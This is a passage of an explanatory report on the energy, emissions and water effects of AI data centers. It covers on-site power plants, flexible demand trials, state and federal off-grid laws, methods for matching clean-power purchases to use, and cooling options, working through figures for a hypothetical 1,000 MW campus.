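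A new plant elsewhere can protect households from higher capacity prices if it is dependable when supply is tightest. Grid operators credit each kind of plant with only the share of its capacity they expect to help at those times. PJM credits solar panels with 12%, according to *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), the investment bank Lazard's yearly comparison of power costs. Adding four-hour batteries with half the panels' capacity raises the figure to 30%. To cover the reference campus this way, a developer would need about 3,300 MW of panels and 1,700 MW of batteries. The plant also has to open by the time the campus does. If the campus starts two years earlier, households pay the higher capacity prices for those two years.

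Developers like on-site plants mainly because they may shorten the time to power, which runs from choosing a site to having electricity for its computers. Connecting a new facility to the grid can take five to ten years, according to Mondaq's *The DATA Act Of 2026 And The Future Of Data Center Development*. An off-grid campus avoids that wait, and a campus with interim non-firm service can start operating during it. Paying for a plant elsewhere saves no time by itself, because both the campus and the plant still need grid connections.

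So far this hasn't made the average project faster. Latitude Media reports that analysts at the research firm BloombergNEF expected development times to have fallen but found no change at any stage. Developers told them that local permits and grid connections were still holding projects up. *'A bend in the trajectory'* (Munis, 2026) reports that Google and Meta are choosing the grid over independent plants, while Oracle is using on-site gas for its Stargate campuses.

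### What the plants cost and when they could run

Lazard estimates the cost of each megawatt-hour over a plant's life, including construction, financing, fuel and upkeep. These are its unsubsidised figures for July 2026:

| Source | Cost per MWh | Delivery | Main limit on supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, combined cycle | $51–129 | After 2028 for projects at an early stage | Turbines |
| Gas, peaking plants | $144–276 | Also depends on turbine supply | Turbines |
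| Solar with four-hour batteries | $61–156 | Relatively quick | Battery imports, and sunlight |
| New large nuclear | $175–255 | Slow | Few recent US projects |
| Restarted nuclear | about $71 | Potentially quicker than a new plant | Three announced restarts |
| Small modular nuclear | about $214 | 2030 or later | Designs still in development |

A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine, which gets more electricity from the same fuel. Its average cost has risen 15% in a year, and Lazard expects further increases. Lazard puts the cost at about $107 per megawatt-hour at the construction prices suppliers quote for plants opening after 2028. Peaking plants look expensive partly because they sit idle most of the year. A campus that ran the same turbines around the clock would pay less per megawatt-hour but burn more gas than a combined-cycle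 plant for the same amount of electricity.

EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) warns that comparing such costs directly across technologies is misleading. Solar power shows why. In Texas, where Lazard assumes that panels average 22% of their maximum output over a year, the reference campus would need about 4,500 MW of panels to match its yearly consumption. In Lazard's configuration, these would come with about 9,100 MWh of batteries, enough to run the campus for nine hours. That might get it through a clear summer night, but not a winter night or a cloudy week. An off-grid solar campus would therefore need many more panels and batteries, or gas backup, and would cost more than the range in the table.

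On the grid, other plants can supply power when solar and wind output falls. Including the cost of that backup capacity, Lazard estimates $123 per MWh for solar in PJM and $98 for wind, both within the range for combined-cycle gas. But the cost of the cheapest four-hour battery systems rose from $115 per MWh of stored electricity in 2025 to $210 in 2026, which Lazard attributes to import tariffs.

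Fuel cells turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Lazard leaves them out of its comparison, so this section has no like-for-like price for them. They let a developer avoid the wait for a turbine, and they produce less local air pollution, but they still emit carbon dioxide.

Nuclear power would answer the climate objection, but developers have few ways to get it quickly. Restarting a closed plant is cheaper than building a new one, and one of the three announced restarts, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, is for Microsoft. Lazard bases its cost figure for new large reactors on the last two that a US utility completed, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and calls its figure for small reactors highly illustrative.

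### Using less power in the peak hours

A utility must be able to serve its customers on the hottest afternoon or coldest morning of the year. On most other days, many of its plants and wires are partly idle. Suppose a region's demand peaks at 100,000 MW and averages 53,000 MW. If the reference campus runs through the peak, the region needs enough supply for 101,000 MW. If the campus stops for that hour, 100,000 MW is still enough. If the next day's peak is 95,000 MW, the campus can run at full power all day. A new customer can use a great deal of electricity over a year without requiring much new capacity, provided it cuts its use when demand is near its peak.

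In *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) estimated how much room this would create. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas, which cover 95% of US peak demand. They assumed that each area could serve no more than its highest summer and winter peaks from those years. They then added a constant new load and cut it by the excess whenever total demand went over the limit. They looked for the largest new load that would lose only a chosen share of its yearly electricity.

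With cuts of 0.25%, the 22 areas had room for 76,000 MW, equal to 76 reference campuses. The table gives the results and shows what each limit would mean for a campus that took an average share of the cuts.

| Share of yearly electricity cut | Room for new load | Hours with some cut | Average length of a cut | Campus loses | Average cut in those hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76,000 MW | 85 | 1.7 hours | 21,900 MWh | 258 MW |
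| 0.5% | 98,000 MW | 177 | 2.1 hours | 43,800 MWh | 247 MW |
| 1% | 126,000 MW | 366 | 2.5 hours | 87,600 MWh | 239 MW |

At 0.25%, the campus would give up as much electricity each year as in a complete 22-hour shutdown, but spread over about 50 shorter cuts, most of them partial. For an AI developer, losing 0.25% of a year's computing is a small sacrifice if it brings power sooner.

Some hours require much deeper cuts than the average. At the 0.25% limit, the new load has to fall by more than a quarter in about 35 of the 85 hours, and by more than half in about 12. But these are the cuts needed after 76,000 MW of new load has arrived. The first flexible campus in a region would have to make far fewer, although its obligations could grow as others joined.

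Norris and colleagues did not account for transmission limits or how quickly power plants can change their output, so they don't claim that the grid could take 76,000 MW. A campus might stay within its region's total supply and still overload the line that serves it. They also left out the reserve plants that utilities keep for demand above past peaks, an omission that would make their estimate too low. Plant closures since those peaks could make it too high in some places. In PJM, they found room for about 13,300 MW at the 0.25% limit. If enough of the data centers in PJM's forecasts could stop drawing power when demand peaks, PJM would need to buy less capacity for them, and its recent shortfall of about 6,800 MW would shrink.

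### The Phoenix trial and what came after

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether software alone could make such cuts. Most of the researchers work for Emerald AI, which makes the software, and the rest work for a local utility, Nvidia or the Electric Power Research Institute. They ran mixtures of training, inference and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on 256 Nvidia GPUs in an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona. Each job had a label for how much it could slow down over three to six hours: not at all, or by up to 10%, 25% or 50%.

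The software could cap a chip's power, pause a job or give it fewer chips. On May 1 and May 3, 2025, it reduced the cluster's power by 25% while demand peaked on two local utilities' networks. It held each reduction for three hours and took 15 minutes to ramp down and up. The team also re-enacted a 2020 emergency on the California grid, cutting power by 15% and then by another 10%. Across 33 experiments and 212 jobs, the software met every power target and no job slowed by more than its label allowed.

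This is good evidence that AI work can slow down on request, but weaker evidence about what a whole campus can do. At 400 watts each, the 256 GPUs used about 100 kilowatts, a ten-thousandth of the reference campus's load. Before the tests, the researchers chose the jobs and measured how each one responded to lower power. They also measured the power of the GPUs, which use only about 40% of an AI data center's electricity. If nothing else on the site used less, a 25% cut in GPU power would cut the site's total use by 10%. Cooling and other equipment would also use somewhat less, so the real figure should be higher.

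Even a full 25% cut would not free all the capacity in the Duke study. Colangelo and colleagues write that cuts of roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for up to 100,000 MW, but in Norris and colleagues' results, 25% is the average cut. At the 0.5% limit, a campus would have to cut more than that in 71 of the 177 hours, by pausing more jobs, moving them elsewhere or using its own batteries or generators. By Lazard's figures, a battery able to run the whole reference campus for four hours would cost $266 million to $369 million a year, before tax credits or any income from selling stored power.

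*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), by researchers from Emerald AI, Nvidia, Oracle, National Grid and the Electric Power Research Institute, reports a later trial on a 130-kilowatt cluster. The researchers again cut power use quickly and sustained the cuts while protecting priority jobs, and they also moved work between clusters in different places. Moving work could help with jobs such as live chatbot replies, which the Phoenix team didn't slow down. But the cluster was still very small. Norris and colleagues note that Google has reduced non-urgent computing at working data centers during periods of grid stress in several US regions, Europe and Taiwan.

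A campus's flexibility saves other customers money only if planners rely on it. If they assume the campus will draw 1,000 MW at the peak, the utility will build for 1,000 MW. Some grid rules now reward customers for agreeing to cut their demand. In 2022 the Texas grid operator created an interim process for large users that wanted to connect within two years, and it let those whose demand it could control ask to have their connection studied as a flexible load. Pacific Gas and Electric has a California pilot that gives large users quicker service if they cut back when the local network is full. The arrangement can be temporary. A campus that pays for firm service might accept cuts for a few years, until the utility finishes the upgrades.

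### Laws on private power

In most states a company can own a power plant and use the electricity itself. But a 500 MW plant can cost billions of dollars, and many developers would prefer another company to build and own it. In many states one utility has the exclusive right to sell electricity in its territory. National Law Review's *Bring, Buy, or Build?* (2026) explains that in those states, a plant owner that sells power to a data center next door may be making an illegal retail sale, even if the developer is willing to pay for everything.

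Ohio removed this obstacle in August 2025. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4928.73* (2025), an outside company can own a plant that supplies one large business customer or a group of them. The plant must connect directly to the customer's side of the meter without using a utility's wires. It must stand on land that the customer or the plant's owner controls, or next to the customer. According to Gongwer's *HB 15 Summary*, the law also exempts these systems from being classified as public utilities.

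New Hampshire's law also took effect that August, but it requires much stricter separation. Under *Off-Grid Electricity Provider* (2025), the supplier can't connect to the state's grid, even for backup, and can't cross a public road or a state boundary. In practice, the plant and the data center need to share one block of land. In return, the supplier is exempt from utility regulation, but it loses the exemption immediately if it connects to the grid. An analyst at an energy think tank, quoted in Acadia Center's *New state law could power cryptomining, data centers in New Hampshire*, thought the law could protect consumers from the price spikes caused by businesses that use a lot of power.

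Reason's *The Best Way To Keep Data Centers From Driving Up Electricity Costs* presents both laws as ways of isolating a data center's energy needs from the grid. That is accurate for New Hampshire, but Ohio's law doesn't require isolation. An Ohio data center can have both a private plant and a grid connection, and the utility can charge it for any grid service it uses. Ohio's law therefore makes private plants easier to finance but doesn't ensure that households are unaffected.

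Senator Tom Cotton's DATA Act would take an approach closer to New Hampshire's nationwide. It would exempt off-grid suppliers from federal utility regulation, including reliability standards, if they served only new loads that had never had a retail supplier. Unlike in New Hampshire, these suppliers could use public rights-of-way. State and local rules on where to build would still apply, so a county could still object to a data center and its power plant.

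### Carbon, exhaust and gas prices

A developer that builds a gas plant to protect household bills gives climate groups a stronger objection. Lazard's figures make it possible to estimate the emissions. A carbon price of $20 a ton raises the low-end cost of combined-cycle power from $51 to $59 per MWh, which implies about 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per MWh. For the reference campus:

8.76 million MWh × 0.4 tons = 3.5 million tons a year.

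The same method gives 0.6 tons for peaking plants, or 5.3 million tons a year. A developer that couldn't get a combined-cycle plant and used simpler turbines instead would emit close to the higher figure. Neither figure includes methane leaks from wells and pipelines. A campus that bought from the grid would also make other plants burn more gas, so not all of a private plant's emissions are additional.

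If Amazon's West Texas site used 7,600 MW around the clock, it would emit about 27 million tons of carbon dioxide a year at the combined-cycle rate. Pomerantz writes that the project would probably become the country's largest single carbon polluter if Amazon completed it.

Neighbours' more immediate complaint is air pollution. A private plant's gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog and fine particles, near people who already object to the data center. Flexible demand can cause the same problem, since Norris and colleagues count a switch to on-site generators as a cut in demand. Many backup generators burn diesel, and demand cuts are often needed on hot days, when smog is already worst. In 2023, Virginia's environmental regulators dropped a plan to let data centers rely on diesel generators. Batteries avoid the exhaust but cost more than running generators the site already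 has.

Gas plants can also raise household bills even if they never connect to the grid, because they buy fuel in the same market as everyone else, and no large-load tariff would recover that cost. Lazard estimates that a 25% increase in the gas price adds about $7 per MWh to combined-cycle power. An average household that got all its electricity from such plants would pay about $6 more a month, and more still if it heated with gas. One campus couldn't raise the national price that much. Many large ones together might noticeably raise prices, especially where pipelines are full, but how much would depend on how quickly producers could drill and build.

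### A campus that never joins the grid

Critics also worry that private plants will leave fewer customers to pay the grid's fixed costs. This is a serious problem when an existing customer leaves. In the earlier worked example, a household's monthly bill rose from $149.92 to $164.92 when the reference campus closed after five years and paid nothing more. The bill would rise by the same amount if the campus stayed open but disconnected from the grid.

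If the campus had never joined the grid, the utility would not have built plants and wires for it, and the household would still pay $149.92. The DATA Act's restriction to new loads follows the same logic. The Cato Institute report that Reason quotes is right that off-grid data centers can have "zero cost to taxpayers and ratepayers", but only if they have little effect on gas prices and stay out of the demand forecasts that PJM uses to buy capacity.

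But households miss out on a possible saving. Pomerantz wants data centers to get faster grid access in exchange for paying for and using power in ways that benefit all customers. In the worked example, the best case for that bargain is a campus flexible enough to need no new plants or wires. If it paid the average rate, the existing $2 billion of yearly fixed costs would be spread over 48.76 TWh instead of 40 TWh, and the household's bill would fall by about $9 a month, to $140.94. The actual saving would be smaller, because any real campus would need some new plants or wires, and a developer that offered flexibility would probably demand a lower rate in return.

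## Clean-power purchases and what they do to emissions

A developer can avoid the emissions of a private gas plant by connecting to the grid and paying for clean generation elsewhere. Google matched 100% of its electricity use with renewable purchases in 2025 for the ninth straight year, according to ESG Post's *Google cuts operational emissions amid AI energy surge*. Meta says it has done the same with clean energy since 2020. Their data centers can still run on gas at night, because the companies match purchases to use over a whole year, while the grid supplies power from whichever plants are running at the time.

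### Contracts and certificates

In a power purchase agreement, a company promises to buy a plant's output at an agreed price, often for 10 to 20 years. The plant's owner can use that promise to borrow the money to build it. In many of these contracts, the company never receives the electricity. The owner sells it in the local market, and one side pays the other the difference between the market price and the agreed price. If the agreed price is $50 per MWh, the company pays the owner $10 per MWh when the market price is $40, and the owner pays the company $10 per MWh when it is $60.

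For each megawatt-hour, the owner also gets a renewable energy certificate. The owner can pass the certificate to the company under the contract or sell it separately to someone else. Whoever claims the clean power retires the certificate so that nobody else can count it. Several studies cited in *System-level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-free Electricity Procurement Strategies*, by Xu, Ricks and colleagues, found that certificates bought separately lead to little or no extra clean generation.

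The Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, which writes the carbon accounting rules that most large companies follow, asks companies to report two emissions figures for purchased electricity. The location-based figure uses the average emission rate of the grids where a company operates. The market-based figure reflects the company's electricity contracts and certificates. A developer cannot use either figure to cancel the emissions from gas turbines on its own site, which companies report separately.

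The two figures can differ widely. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had location-based emissions of 15.1 million tons and market-based emissions of 2.8 million in 2025, according to figures reviewed in Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*. In North America, contracts reduced the reported figure from 11.7 million tons to under 0.8 million. Alphabet also reported that 100% of its electricity was renewable, a share that includes renewable power already on its local grids. In 2025 Computer Weekly quoted a critic of Google who said that market-based figures use clean energy bought elsewhere "to obscure real emissions". But the location-based figure is also flawed, because a company gets no credit even for a wind farm that nobody would have built without its contract.

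### Three ways to match

Annual matching compares two yearly totals:

annual share = clean MWh bought in the year ÷ MWh used in the year

Hourly matching counts clean power only if a plant on the same grid generated it in the hour when the company used it. A surplus at noon can't make up for a shortage at midnight:

hourly share = sum over all hours of the smaller of (clean MWh generated, MWh used) ÷ MWh used in the year

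Emissions matching counts carbon instead of electricity. It relies on the marginal emission rate, which is how much a grid's emissions change when demand there rises or falls slightly:

net emissions = sum over all hours of (MWh used × marginal rate where used − clean MWh generated × marginal rate where generated)

Under emissions matching, a company can claim to have no net emissions if its clean-power purchases avoid at least as much as its electricity use emits. This method rewards building a solar farm on a grid that burns a lot of coal, even if the company has no data center there. Xu and colleagues list Amazon and Meta among the companies that preferred this method, and Google and Microsoft among those planning to match their electricity use with clean power hour by hour.

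### The reference campus buys solar power

Suppose the reference campus, which uses 8.76 TWh a year, buys the same amount of solar power on its own grid. That is 24,000 MWh on an average day. Assume the sun rises at 6 a.m. and sets at 6 p.m., and solar output follows half a sine wave in between.

| Time of day | Solar output per hour | Uncovered per day | Surplus per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. | 0 | 12,000 MWh | 0 |
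| 6 to 7 a.m. and 5 to 6 p.m. | 409 MWh | 1,182 MWh | 0 |
| 7 a.m. to 5 p.m. | 1,199 to 3,106 MWh | 0 | 13,182 MWh |

The panels cover 10,818 of the 24,000 MWh, or 45%. If efficient gas plants supply the rest at 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per MWh, the uncovered hours emit:

13,182 MWh × 365 × 0.4 tons = 1.9 million tons a year

The true coverage would be below 45% because extra sun in June doesn't help on a cloudy day in December. Adding the 9,100 MWh of batteries from the earlier off-grid solar campus example would raise the hourly share to about 83% on an average day, before storage losses.

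The campus could describe the same purchase in very different ways. The first row below uses 0.35 tons per MWh, roughly what Alphabet's location-based emissions imply for the grids it uses.

| Method | Result for the campus |
|---|---|
| Location-based accounting | 3.1 million tons |
| Annual matching | 100% clean |
| Hourly matching | 45% clean, with 1.9 million tons from the other hours |
| Emissions matching, 0.4 tons per MWh in every hour | No net emissions |
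| Emissions matching, 0.2 tons per MWh in surplus hours | 1.0 million tons |

The last row describes a grid with so much solar power already that more of it at noon displaces less gas.

### What the purchases change

None of these figures measures how much the purchase cut carbon dioxide emissions. That depends on additionality, meaning whether the purchase causes clean generation that would not otherwise exist. Nobody can observe what the grid would have been like without the purchase, so Xu and colleagues, a Princeton-led team, modeled the western US grid in 2030. Their model calculates which plants, batteries and lines to build, close and run to meet demand at the lowest cost.

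The researchers modelled buyers who made up 10% or 25% of commercial and industrial demand and bought clean power by one of the three methods. They did this separately for California and for Wyoming and Colorado. All the power had to come from new plants in the buyers' own region. They compared each result with a grid where nobody made such purchases and with a grid without the buyers' demand. The second comparison is especially useful for data centers, because a new campus adds no emissions overall if its purchases cut emissions by as much as removing its demand would.

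| Per MWh of the buyers' demand | California | Wyoming and Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions cut by removing the demand | about 0.25 tons | over 0.4 tons |
| Cut from annual or emissions matching | none or negligible | none or negligible |
| Cut from 100% hourly matching | over 0.25 tons | 0.2 to over 0.4 tons |
| Extra cost of annual matching | $0 to $4 | $0 |
| Extra cost of 84% hourly matching | $8 | about $1 |
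| Extra cost of 100% hourly matching | up to $27 | $6 to $15 |

Annual matching did so little because buyers chose the cheapest local source, which in California was solar. Their panels lowered the midday price of power, so other companies built fewer panels. Total solar power hardly changed, and fossil plants ran about as much as before. Emissions matching failed for the same reason. Over several years, a new solar farm mostly replaces another that would have been built, even though it makes a gas plant run less on the day it opens.

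Hourly matching worked because buyers had to pay for clean power at times when it was otherwise unprofitable to supply. The premium of $27 per MWh, about 80% of the modelled wholesale price of power in California, would cost the reference campus $237 million a year. But when the researchers let buyers in Wyoming and Colorado sell unlimited surplus power, buyers at the 10% level built wind farms that generated more than five times what they used. These displaced other wind farms, and nearly all the emissions benefit disappeared.

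The results also depend on government policy. When the researchers required 80% of the region's electricity to be clean, annual matching did cut emissions, for only $1 to $3 per MWh. Utilities could no longer count the clean power that voluntary buyers had claimed, so somebody had to build more. Without that requirement, the model had more certificates than anyone needed. In written answers from ESIG's 2023 webinar on the study, *System-Level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement Strategies*, the researchers put the supply at 43% of the region's electricity demand and the amount that state laws required at about 34%. They had not explored in depth how a smaller surplus would change the results. Data center companies might buy enough to use up the surplus.

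The model also assumed generous federal subsidies, which Congress cut back for wind and solar in 2025. Fewer projects will now be profitable without a long-term buyer, so annual matching may cause more new construction than the study suggests. It probably still reduces emissions much less per megawatt-hour than hourly matching. The Electric Power Research Institute's *System Effects of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement* reached the same ranking with a different model. *On the means, costs, and system-level impacts of 24/7 carbon-free energy procurement* (2024) also found that hourly matching reduces emissions across the whole grid. Google, which has promoted hourly matching, funded Iegor Riepin, one of the researchers on the 2024 paper.

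### The fight over the accounting rules

The GHG Protocol has proposed that large companies count clean power in their market-based emissions figure only if it is generated in the same hour they use electricity and could plausibly reach them. The consultation received nearly 1,100 responses between October 2025 and January 2026, according to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul* reports that only 22% of respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of the responses, so the low support partly reflects the views of those who would have to comply.

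Opponents mainly worried that a stricter rule would make companies buy less clean energy. A company that can honestly claim 100% for almost nothing may not pay much more to claim 60%. If the Princeton results are right, though, the grid loses little when a company gives up on annual matching. Opponents also pointed to the cost of collecting and auditing hourly data. *GHG Protocol consults on changes to Scope 2 emissions reporting*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, warns that certificates could be harder to find overnight. But that scarcity would also make night-time supply worth building. Google's *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* reports that trading in hourly certificates on the PJM grid grew by 437% in a year and that evening hours fetched higher premiums.

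Gavin McCormick, who runs the nonprofit WattTime, told Trellis that some options are both cheap and more effective than hourly matching. Supporters of emissions matching want companies to invest on the grids that burn the most fossil fuel. The Princeton study didn't fully test this, because its buyers had to buy locally. But emissions matching also did almost nothing in Wyoming and Colorado, where buyers were already on a grid with a lot of coal. Investing in a distant solar farm reduces emissions only if nobody else would have built it.

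In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's standards board asked its experts to work on several approaches instead of choosing one. It's unclear how long this will take. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported that a second consultation would come later in 2026 and the final standard in 2027. Three weeks later, *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback* (Nellissery and Todea, 2026) said the consultation was not expected before the second quarter of 2027. The proposal also includes a clause that would keep existing long-term contracts eligible, so developers may be able to keep counting the contracts they are signing now, depending on the cut-off date.

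Another standard-setter, the Science Based Targets initiative, is moving sooner. It approves companies' climate goals and, according to Trellis, has made hourly matching optional for now. But *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reports that big electricity users will have to disclose how well their purchases match their use hour by hour. The reference campus could still claim 100% under annual matching, but it would also have to disclose its 45% hourly match.

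### What developers have bought, and their emissions

Google says in its *2026 Environmental Report* that it signed agreements for more than 12,000 MW of clean energy, including storage, in 2025, more than in the previous two years combined. If all of that were solar running at 22% of capacity, it would generate about 23 TWh a year, nearly twice the growth in Google's electricity use in 2025. But the contracted plants may not be running yet, and in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Google complains of long waits for grid connections and supply-chain delays.

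Meta had contracts for 32,200 MW of clean power by the end of September 2026, including 10,600 MW signed that year, according to S&P Global's *ET Highlights* (2026). Only Amazon and Microsoft had more. Meta's head of clean energy told S&P Global that the company had needed to be more "nimble" as demand surged, and that it was matching its total yearly electricity use worldwide with clean-power purchases, rather than its use in each hour. Meta still prefers to buy on the grids it uses. In the Princeton model, annual matching did little to cut emissions even when buyers bought only locally.

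Nuclear and geothermal plants could supply power at night, but most of the new ones are years away. In October 2025 Google and the energy company NextEra announced plans to reopen the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa, with a target of early 2029. Hermes 2, a small reactor in Tennessee meant to supply Google, and a geothermal project in New Mexico for Meta both had targets of around 2030. Meta also signed a 20-year agreement, starting in 2027, for the output of the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois, which was already running. Xu and colleagues note that buying from an existing plant can be additional if the money keeps it from closing, but it is hard to know whether Clinton would have closed. Batteries can be installed sooner, and Google has piloted hourly certificates for batteries that store solar power for use later in the day.

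Meanwhile, emissions at Google, Amazon and Meta have been rising. Google's total emissions were 18.8 million tons in 2025, up 18% in a year and 82% since 2019, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI race weakens climate pledges at Google, Amazon*. Amazon's were 80.85 million tons, up 16% in a year and 58% since 2019, but that total includes its warehouses and deliveries. *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Meta's emissions rose 45% and that the company was reconsidering its target.

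Google's market-based emissions from electricity fell by 3% in 2025, even though it used 37% more electricity, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Its total emissions rose, largely because of chip and server manufacturing. Clean-power contracts for its data centers don't cover the electricity and materials used to make that hardware.

Google got 65% of its electricity from carbon-free sources by the stricter hourly measure, down from 66% the year before, according to LeMagIT's *Les émissions de Google bondissent de 18 %*. Its total use rose from 31 to 43 TWh, so keeping that share nearly steady took a lot of new clean supply. But the electricity without an hourly match grew from about 10.5 to 15 TWh, and that increase is about half the reference campus's yearly use.

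### Do the purchases meet the climate objection?

Even if every certificate is genuine, a climate group can still object that data centers take clean power from others. Good wind and solar sites, grid connections and construction crews are all limited. Slow Boring, a politics newsletter that generally defends data centers, concedes that clean supply built for them could otherwise have replaced existing fossil plants. A former energy consultant told Trellis that fewer businesses had signed wind and solar contracts in 2026, partly because demand from data centers had pushed prices up and partly because buyers were waiting for the new accounting rules.

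New demand can also keep old plants open. In PJM, the campus's roughly 4,500 MW of panels would count as only about 545 MW of dependable supply. Planners would need another 455 MW, and one cheap source is a coal plant that was about to close. Coal emits about a ton of carbon dioxide per MWh, so a 455 MW plant running 60% of the time would emit 2.4 million tons a year. Some of its output would replace power from other fossil plants, so the net increase would be smaller. Georgia Power, which expects data centers to cause most of its growth in demand, won approval in 2025 to run coal units past their planned closing dates. Batteries or a reopened nuclear plant could solve this problem, but buying more solar power doesn't.

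Some critics think the growth in demand is itself the harm. Joshi (2026), in *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*, attacks Google's AI systems as bloated and energy-hungry in response to the jump in the company's electricity use. The Princeton results partly support this view, because a new data center that matches its electricity use with clean power only on an annual basis is almost as bad for the climate as one that buys no clean power. Hourly matching works much better. In California it cut emissions by more than removing the buyers' demand would have, although in Wyoming and Colorado it did so only when buyers relied on wind, solar and batteries.

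Developers can also argue that they are paying for technology that others will use later. In the Princeton model, nobody built long-duration storage or advanced geothermal plants until hourly buyers needed them. Early orders often make a technology cheaper, as happened with solar panels, and this could eventually matter more than the data centers' emissions. But the study covers a single planning period, so it can't show how far prices would fall. The argument is much weaker for companies that match annually, because they can buy cheap wind and solar and leave the expensive night-time supply to someone else.

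Slow Boring answers the objection about demand by arguing that a useful new technology can justify some extra emissions. Its example is a hypothetical machine that prevents all cancer in America but needs 100 TWh of electricity. Most people would want it built, even if gas plants supplied some of the power. The newsletter doesn't claim that AI is that valuable, but it cites companies' heavy spending on data centers as evidence that AI has economic value. However, investors don't bear the harm from the warming, and the newsletter points out that much of it falls on people in the tropics, who may get little of the benefit. Even with better power contracts, someone who thinks AI is worthless or harmful has no reason to accept any extra emissions for it.

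### A carbon charge on data centers

The newsletter therefore proposes that data centers pay a carbon tax equal to the global cost of the damage from their emissions. Voters usually dislike carbon taxes because these taxes raise household costs, but this one would fall on an industry many voters already dislike. The newsletter also proposes penalising American companies that move their computing to countries without a similar tax.

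The proposal leaves open how to decide which emissions belong to a data center, and the answer would determine what the tax achieves. Suppose the charge is $100 a ton and the reference campus has bought its 8.76 TWh of solar power:

- If regulators accept annual matching, the campus pays nothing.
- If they use the grid's average emissions, it pays about $307 million a year, whether or not it buys clean power.
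- If they count the uncovered hours, it pays about $192 million a year, or $22 per MWh.

Only the last rule gives the developer a reason to use clean power at night. By the Princeton estimates, full hourly matching would cost less than the tax in Wyoming and Colorado and roughly the same in California. A legislature that wanted such a tax would have to settle the dispute over hourly matching, which the GHG Protocol has left open.

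## Cooling without water

Water is the most common complaint in press accounts of local opposition to data centers, according to a Heatmap analysis that Understanding AI cites. A developer can stop nearly all the evaporation on its own site by buying different cooling equipment. That equipment usually uses more electricity, so it can add to complaints about bills and emissions.

### How heat leaves a chip

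Heat leaves an AI data center in two stages. First, air or liquid carries it from the chips to a heat exchanger elsewhere in the building. AI chips produce so much heat in a small space that they often need liquid cooling, in which a pump circulates liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. A second system then passes the heat to the outside air. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* that the first stage consumes no water, even when it uses liquid, because the same liquid keeps circulating. Any cooling water that evaporates does so in the second stage.

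A data center with a sealed loop near the chips can still evaporate a lot of water outside. A 1,000 MW campus under construction in Boone County, Indiana, has a closed loop that recirculates water. But its owner has also reserved 8 million gallons a day of local water capacity, which Han and colleagues link to evaporative cooling in the hottest weather.

Evaporation is an efficient way to remove heat because water absorbs so much energy as it turns to vapour. Warming a litre of water by 10°C absorbs about 0.012 kWh of heat, while evaporating it absorbs about 0.67 kWh. Removing 1 kWh of heat by evaporation alone takes about 1.5 litres of water and a little electricity for pumps and fans.

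Evaporation can also cool things below the temperature of the surrounding air, which is why sweating works on a hot day. The lowest temperature it can reach is the wet-bulb temperature, which depends on humidity. On a desert afternoon at 38°C and 20% humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is about 21°C. Without evaporation or refrigeration, a cooling system can't get below the air temperature of 38°C.

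### Equipment that evaporates less

A traditional cooling tower evaporates water all year. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans blowing outside air over pipes of warm liquid. It needs no water, but the air has to be a few degrees cooler than the liquid. Air-cooled servers need a liquid loop at around 29°C, which a dry cooler can't maintain by itself on a hot afternoon. Liquid-cooled servers can work with a loop at around 40°C, so dry coolers can serve them for much more of the year. But at least 20% of the heat in a typical liquid-cooled rack leaves through air, and removing that heat requires the cooler loop.

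When the weather is too hot for outside air alone, many sites evaporate water to cool the incoming air. *Inside Microsoft’s two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth* (Priest and Solomon, 2026) describes older Microsoft sites that use water only when the outside temperature is above 85°F (29.4°C), which is about 10% of the year in Virginia and up to 40% in Phoenix.

A chiller is a large refrigerator that can cool the loop below the outside temperature. An air-cooled chiller evaporates no water but uses more electricity than a water-cooled chiller, which sends its heat to a cooling tower. In simulations for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, water-cooled chillers that made no use of cool weather used the most water of any system.

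Developers can also use reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater, for evaporative cooling. Microsoft gets 79% of its water in San Antonio, Texas, from recycled, reused or other non-potable sources. Marana, Arizona, refuses to supply drinking water for data center cooling. Western Water's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) reports that an irrigation district was expected to supply non-potable water to a proposed site there. Reclaimed water spares the drinking supply, but it still evaporates during cooling, so a river that used to receive the treated wastewater gets less.

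Developers can change the cooling method after a project meets resistance, as they did for Project Blue after the city of Tucson, Arizona, refused it.

### Yearly and hottest-day water use

Two ratios make it possible to compare these systems:

PUE = total electricity used by the site ÷ electricity used by its computers

WUE = litres of water consumed on site ÷ kWh used by its computers

PUE stands for power usage effectiveness and WUE for water usage effectiveness. Lower is better for both, and a PUE of 1 would mean that the computers used all the site's electricity. Large technology companies' sites mostly have a PUE of around 1.1. If the reference campus has a PUE of 1.1 with evaporative cooling, its computers use 7.96 of its 8.76 TWh a year. Han and colleagues use a WUE of 1.2 litres per kWh for planning cooling towers, so the campus would consume:

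7.96 billion kWh × 1.2 litres = 9.6 billion litres, or 2.5 billion gallons a year

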